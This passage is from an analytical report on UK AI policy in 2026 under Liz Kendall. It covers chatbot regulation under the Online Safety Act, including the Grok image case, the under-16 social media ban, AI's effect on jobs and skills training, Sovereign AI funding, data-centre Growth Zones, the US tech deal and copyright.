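Ofcom added in its February update that a private chatbot that can produce pornography must use age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom also said that the Act does not necessarily apply to everything a regulated chatbot produces. For example, if a chatbot with web search makes an image without searching, the rules on illegal content generally do not apply to that image unless users can share it.

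The Act covered Grok only in part. Other users could see the pictures Grok made on X, so Ofcom could investigate X. In the standalone Grok service, only the user saw the pictures, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether xAI was using proper age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February.

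The distinction makes much less sense for a chatbot, which can produce harmful material without anyone else being involved, than it did when the main danger online was what other people posted.

### Closing the gap

Kendall planned to address the harm through two bills. The Crime and Policing Bill would deal with illegal content from chatbots, for both adults and children. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill would let ministers act on a consultation about children's lives online, which she had launched on 2 March. She needed both because some of the harm she worried about was legal. She told peers that some children were forming harmful personal relationships with chatbots, and a ban on illegal content would not prevent that. The plan followed her case-by-case approach to regulation.

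Both bills became law on 29 April, but apart from the new criminal offence, they mostly gave ministers powers to make rules for chatbots later. According to Clyde & Co, the Crime and Policing Act lets the secretary of state make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Section 70 of the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers require particular internet services to prevent or restrict children's access to protect them from harm. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected the government to use these powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation.

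Before unrest broke out in Belfast, Kendall had asked Ofcom to speed up new rules on how platforms should respond in a crisis. In July, Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, pointed out that, according to Kendall's letter, these rules would still apply to generative AI only if it met the user-to-user definition. Kendall replied that she was working within the current legislation.

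### The ban for under-16s

Pressure from Parliament settled whether there would be new restrictions before the consultation on children's lives online could. In January the Lords voted for restrictions on social media for under-16s, and the Commons rejected a Lords amendment in April. Wiggin's *Social Media for Under 16s* explains that, as the children's bill completed its passage, the government promised some form of restrictions after the consultation. Lewis Silkin noted that this promise applied whatever the consultation found.

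In June ministers announced a ban on social media companies serving under-16s. It is due to begin in spring 2027 and will cover services such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, according to Ashtons Legal's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*. The government also promised to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers on other services, including games, and to require effective age checks. Chatbots would have to block under-18s from features designed for sexually explicit interaction. This requirement is narrower than the concern Kendall raised in March, since a child can become dependent on a chatbot that never discusses sex.

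In its July response to the consultation, the UK government said nine in ten parents backed a ban, though parents who answer a consultation may feel more strongly than most. It promised new default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds to limit infinite scrolling and overnight use, and further action on the issues people had raised, including chatbots.

On 8 July Emily Darlington asked Kendall what would motivate companies to make their platforms safer for children if there were officially no children on them. Kendall said the companies "had their chance to make it safe and they failed". She also thought a ban was simpler for parents and would change what families regarded as normal. She admitted that many children would get round it, as some had in Australia, so companies would still have to meet all their duties under the Online Safety Act. Those duties give companies a legal reason to protect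 these children, but in practice the children will still depend on companies that Kendall said had failed to make their platforms safe.

Darlington suggested following Canada, where companies could have a ban lifted by making their services safer. Kendall said she would not discuss lifting a ban before Parliament had legislated for it. Her refusal removed one incentive for companies to improve but gave parents a clearer rule.

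The main expert criticism in that hearing came from neuroscientists who had given evidence to the committee. As Darlington summarised it, the strongest link with poor mental health was the total time children spent online, whether on TikTok or an educational site, because they lost sleep as a result. The ban would not limit time on Discord or Roblox, so children could move there. Darlington described the link as a correlation, which does not show that less time online would improve children's health, or that a ban on social media would fail. Kendall wanted to see the evidence. She pointed to official guidance on screen time and to possible overnight curfews, but the curfews were for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could still use social media.

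Kendall had also made a good argument against strict age limits in December, when she opposed a smartphone ban because children would reach 16 with no experience of the online world and suddenly have to cope with it. A social media ban is narrower but creates a similar problem, though the default settings for older teenagers should soften the change. She also told MPs that month that a perfect randomised trial of whether social media harms children's mental health would take over three years, and that she might need to act sooner. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Doubts still linger over UK bill that sets social media curbs* that lawmakers were still divided over whether restrictions would make teenagers safer.

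Another part of Kendall's programme continued after she left. In June the government gave technology companies three months to show how they would stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Nandy told MPs on 8 September that Apple and Google had made significant commitments but had not done enough (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). She promised a law requiring protections on devices and thanked Kendall for her part in the plan.

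### Eight years to make a law work

By July Kendall thought that Parliament was part of the problem. She told the committee that eight years after the initial idea, the Online Safety Act was still not fully in force, which was "just not good enough". In December she had said that full implementation would take until autumn 2027. AI chatbots had barely existed when the debate about the Act began. She pointed out that MPs vote on taxes every year in a Finance Bill, and suggested that they needed a quicker way to update the law on technology.

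Darlington proposed a standing committee to keep online safety law up to date. Kendall was willing to consider anything that preserved Parliament's scrutiny, but did not want to give ministers "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament without passing a new one. Yet the powers she had obtained in April, as Stephenson Harwood describes them, would let ministers do much the same to the Online Safety Act, and she did not explain the difference. Such powers would probably let ministers respond to a new kind of chatbot faster than another bill would allow, but Parliament would have less control over the details.

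She also had doubts about enforcement. She had asked Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, to review the regulator, with the results due in the autumn. Samantha Niblett, a Labour member, said there was a general feeling that Ofcom had protected big technology companies rather than consumers. Kendall replied that Cheshire "definitely does not think that". Better staff and clearer priorities might help Ofcom gather evidence faster, but it would still have to give companies time to respond, and it could not investigate harms that the Act did not cover.

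## Jobs, British AI companies and copyright

Most of Kendall's economic policy needed money rather than new law, so she could act faster on it than on online safety. She wanted British workers and businesses to use AI widely and British companies to build more of it. Copyright was the exception, because any real change needed an Act of Parliament.

### "Some jobs will go"

*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), delivered on 28 January, was her first on AI as technology secretary. She argued that the countries that gained most from past technologies were those that adopted them most widely, not always those that invented them. She therefore wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She said people would accept this only if they thought AI was safe and expected help when it changed their work, so the government could not be a "bystander".

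"Some jobs will go," Kendall said. "Others will be created in their place." She said this always happens with new technologies. History partly supports this claim over the long run, but it does not show that the new jobs will come soon enough or go to the people who lost the old ones. Kendall partly accepted this when she promised to protect communities from "the mistakes of past industrial change".

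According to Westminster Brief's *AI labour market changes*, a minister told the House of Lords on 25 February that the government was planning for all possible outcomes. A peer then complained that it did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them. PoliticsHome quoted a written answer in which the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment.

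### The Future of Work Unit

Kendall announced the Future of Work Unit in the Bloomberg speech. The unit, based in her own department, DSIT, would study AI's effect on jobs and coordinate help from other departments. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, had recommended such a unit a year earlier, but at the centre of government, according to its *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026).

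The same day, DSIT published a review of the evidence, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of British workers were in occupations with tasks AI could perform or improve, compared with about 60% in the United States. For roughly half of these workers, AI seemed more likely to help than to replace them.

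Between 2022 and 2025, British job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in the least exposed, according to the consultancy McKinsey. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. Another study found that the drop in adverts was mainly in well-paid occupations and that adverts returned to their original level after about 20 months.

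DSIT did not conclude that AI was the cause. An occupation can be exposed to AI without employers using it, and many exposed industries are also sensitive to interest rates, which had risen. The 21% fall in the least exposed occupations suggests that something other than AI explains much of the decline. A detailed Danish study found no measurable effect of AI on workers' pay or hours. But nearly all this research used data from before 2026, and AI agents were much weaker then.

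The unit planned to publish regular updates on hiring, AI use and early careers. Narayan told MPs that it would become part of the Chancellor's new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and DSIT. According to *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, the unit's work programme would continue there. In *AI and the future of work*, the AI Security Institute described a pilot study it ran alongside the unit to measure how much AI raised workers' productivity in common tasks.

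By November 2026 ministers still saw "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", according to *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written parliamentary answer. The institute's chair, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson, was gloomier. Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar*, citing the Financial Times, reported that he thought companies were using AI mainly to cut staff and that young people starting their careers were among those most at risk. Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave or by hiring fewer graduates, and a search for workers replaced by AI could easily miss those cuts.

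### Ten million workers

Kendall raised Starmer's 2030 training target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million, almost a third of the workforce, with at least 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses. She called it the biggest effort to improve the nation's skills since Harold Wilson's government created the Open University.

The comparison makes the programme look better than it is, because an Open University degree takes years and some of the free online courses take under 20 minutes. The courses teach people to use AI for tasks such as drafting text and routine administration. Skills England, a government agency, wrote a benchmark for basic AI skills at work, which *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) describes as supporting the programme. People who complete a course that meets the benchmark receive a virtual badge. Longer training, including six-week online courses, also counts, and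 the OECD notes that some courses lead to professional qualifications.

Kendall said in June that the programme had delivered 1.7 million courses by April (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). That was about 170,000 a month since the previous June, slightly more than the rate needed to reach 10 million by the end of 2030. But the target is for 10 million workers, and one worker can take several courses, so the programme could have made less progress than the figure suggests.

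A more serious doubt is that short courses may not address the problem Kendall described. They may help an office worker use AI with more confidence, and she argued that employers prefer to hire people with AI skills and pay them more, but they do little for a graduate whose first job no longer exists. Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect and a member of the unit's expert panel, warned that cutting junior jobs now could leave employers short of experienced staff later, and he wanted a coordinated workforce plan (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). In September 2026 the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, judged that British workers did not yet have the skills to make transformative use of AI (Grant, 2026, *Building an AI-ready workforce*).

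Kendall's June package addressed the problem more directly. She set up an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and businesses, with an initial £20 million, to study how entry-level work was changing and how employers could redesign it. School leavers in the North West with few qualifications would get a summer AI course, and a guaranteed apprenticeship if they completed it. Unlike an online badge, these measures offered a route into a job, but they were far smaller than the mass training programme.

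She also said workers should have a say in how their employers introduced AI, so that change happened "with them and not to them". She asked employers to talk to their staff and unions, but did not announce a legal duty to do so. More than 30 large companies agreed to share information on how they used AI at work, according to *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. This could give the government better evidence than job adverts do, although the companies that volunteer may be those that have had the best experiences with AI.

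Her successors kept the 10 million target and added money. John Healey promised more than £600 million for AI before the October Budget and said the technology would not leave workers behind (Koopman, 2026, *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*). The institute's share was £23 million, according to another written answer, *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026).

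In her November essay, Kendall wrote that jobs were arguably a more immediate concern than AI's existential risks, and that some would "disappear altogether". She also wanted a named AI minister in every department, just as every department had a Brexit minister when Britain left the European Union. Each minister would set out what AI meant for their department's work and produce a strategy linked to the government's next Spending Review. She argued that one AI minister attending Cabinet could not do this alone, especially now that DSIT no longer existed.

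The idea has some merit, because the departments responsible for benefits, schools and hospitals will have to deal with AI's effects whatever the AI minister decides. But the title alone would not give these ministers money or expertise. When Kendall launched Sovereign AI in April (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026), she complained that too many decisions were "shunted between too many departments". A minister in each department could make that worse unless someone at the centre of government could settle disagreements.

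### Sovereignty as leverage

At RUSI in April, Kendall defined AI sovereignty as depending less on others in areas of strategic importance and having more leverage over the decisions that matter most. Some countries understand it as building everything themselves, from power stations and chips to models, but she thought this was unrealistic for Britain. Britain would keep buying foreign technology but would also make things that other countries needed, and so become an "indispensable partner".

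Kendall was concerned that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. In *24 Months*, she said it was much harder to make social media safer for children because none of the major companies was British, so she wanted AI companies "at the table who answer to Britain".

The £500 million Sovereign AI fund was central to Kendall's plan to produce British AI companies. An independent committee chooses which companies to back, without ministers' involvement. Companies can also use the country's largest supercomputers for free and get visa decisions for foreign researchers within one working day. The fund will also pay the legal fees of a start-up that wants to become a British company. Its investments include Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, the chip company Olix, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind scientist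 David Silver.

The fund is small by the industry's standards. Ineffable alone raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Free computing and quick visas may therefore matter more than the fund's cash, since private investors cannot offer visas. Kendall had promised to work at the speed of private investors, but one founder replied to her essay that he had spent two years trying to show his technology to the government and had received only an administrative letter. This is one person's account, and the fund was right to turn some companies away.

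The £1.1 billion hardware plan followed on 8 June. Kendall explained it the next day in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*:

- £750 million for a supercomputer that uses several kinds of chip
- £150 million from the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, for a new fund run by the American firm Playground Global
- £120 million to take new chips from first idea to tested prototype
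- £80 million for skills, including bursaries and PhD places

One computer therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the plan. The most original part is how the government will buy chips for it. The government will promise in advance to spend £150 million on new chips for inference, which means running a model after its training, and then spend another £250 million on the most successful ones. The advance promise lets a start-up show investors that it has a likely customer before it has a finished product. Kendall noted that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would be worth $50 billion to Britain, but that figure is not a forecast.

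She defended such bets by citing Inmos, a chip company that the Labour government backed in the 1970s and whose former staff, she said, later helped to build Arm. The story also shows the limits of her policy. The state sold Inmos in 1984, and it later passed to a foreign owner. Arm is indispensable in the way Kendall wanted, because its chip designs are in nearly every smartphone. But the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of it, so Britain has the jobs and expertise but much less say over what Arm does.

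### Growth Zones and the missing £60 billion

AI Growth Zones are areas the government chose for data centres. Each was to receive £5 million to help local businesses adopt AI and to train local workers. Kendall argued that Britain needed more data centres at home to keep health records and defence data secure. A data centre in Britain is subject to British law but may belong to an American company and run on American chips, so the zones do more for security and local growth than for Britain's technological independence.

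In January she said the first four zones would create more than 10,000 jobs and generate £100 billion of investment. In March her figures for the zones were 15,000 jobs and £40 billion. Because the investment figure fell while the jobs figure rose, the two sets probably covered different commitments or periods, in which case the public could not use them to judge progress.

Both were also promises rather than results. In January she spoke of jobs the zones would create, in June she spoke of 15,000 jobs "being created", and in November she said AI was already creating jobs there. She did not say how many people were working in the zones or how many of the jobs would last beyond construction. Her successors now expect government-supported data centres to create jobs and offer young people paid apprenticeships.

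### The American deal

Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, within two weeks of Kendall's appointment. The agreement covers cooperation on AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power and is not legally binding. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, most of it from Microsoft.

The United States suspended work on the deal that December because of wider trade disputes, including those over Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The argument over Grok, which began a few weeks later, added to the tension. In April 2026 Kendall said Britain remained committed to the deal "with all its potential benefits".

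Some of the private investment was also in doubt. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its planned British data centre project, citing energy costs and regulation, and journalists reported that other promised investments had not materialised. Companies can usually back out of investments they have announced, so ministers should not have treated announcements as money already spent. The pause gave some support to Kendall's case for British companies, although high energy prices affect them too.

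Kendall saw no conflict between the deal and her wish to depend less on American technology. "Stronger nations make for better allies," she told RUSI. In a June speech she welcomed the expansion of OpenAI and Anthropic in London and also called for more British control. The two aims are compatible as long as American companies bring skills and customers that British companies can use, but they conflict when a public body has to choose between a British product and a better American one. Kendall's answer in *24 Months* was to buy British "where British is best", which avoids the difficult cases.

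Kendall went further in her November essay. She wanted a clear target for the public sector to buy more British technology and a plan from every department to shift its spending, though she did not suggest a figure. She also asked what Sovereign AI could do with funding like that of the British Business Bank, which invests about £2 billion a year. American venture capitalists had put $194 billion into AI the year before, more than six times the total for Britain and the EU combined. Britain cannot match that, so even a much larger fund would have to concentrate on a few areas, as Kendall had argued in January.

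### Copyright

Developers train AI models on huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles. British law generally requires permission to copy them, and its exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024, before Kendall took over, ministers proposed a wider exception that would let developers copy work for commercial training unless its owner had opted out. The main alternative was licensing, which requires developers to get permission first and usually to pay.

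Parliament left this choice open in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Peers had repeatedly tried to make developers disclose which works they used, but the government resisted. The Act instead required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 2026.

Musicians, writers and publishers strongly opposed the opt-out. They argued that it unfairly put the work on rights holders, since an author would have to find and protect every copy of a book online, including copies on other people's websites. They wanted licences and enough transparency to know when a developer had used their work. In the government's online consultation, 88% of respondents favoured requiring licences in all cases and only 3% favoured the opt-out plan. Respondents were self-selected, but the result still showed that ministers had very little support for the plan.

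AI companies replied that they could not negotiate over millions of separate works, and that strict rules would send training abroad. Some, including OpenAI, wanted a broader exception than the one ministers had proposed. The point about training abroad is strong. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. A licensing law that covered only training in Britain could therefore push data centres abroad without getting British artists paid. Transparency rules for any model sold in Britain would be harder to avoid.

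In March 2026 Kendall dropped the government's preference for the opt-out but did not choose licensing instead. This was a concession to the creative industries because existing copyright law stayed in place. However, artists who do not know what a developer copied will still struggle to enforce that law.

Ministers had also not decided how much developers should disclose about their training data or how smaller creators would be paid. Unlike a large publisher, an illustrator probably cannot negotiate with an AI company, and collective licences would help only if somebody could work out whose pictures a developer had used. Labels on AI-made work could help audiences, but many artists use AI for small edits, so ministers would have to decide how much AI use requires a label.

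Digital replicas are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. Copyright protects a recording of a singer but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a developer could pay for every song it used and still produce a convincing imitation. Britain has no general right to control one's own likeness. A new right could protect actors and singers, but Parliament would have to make exceptions for satire and for people who naturally sound like someone else.
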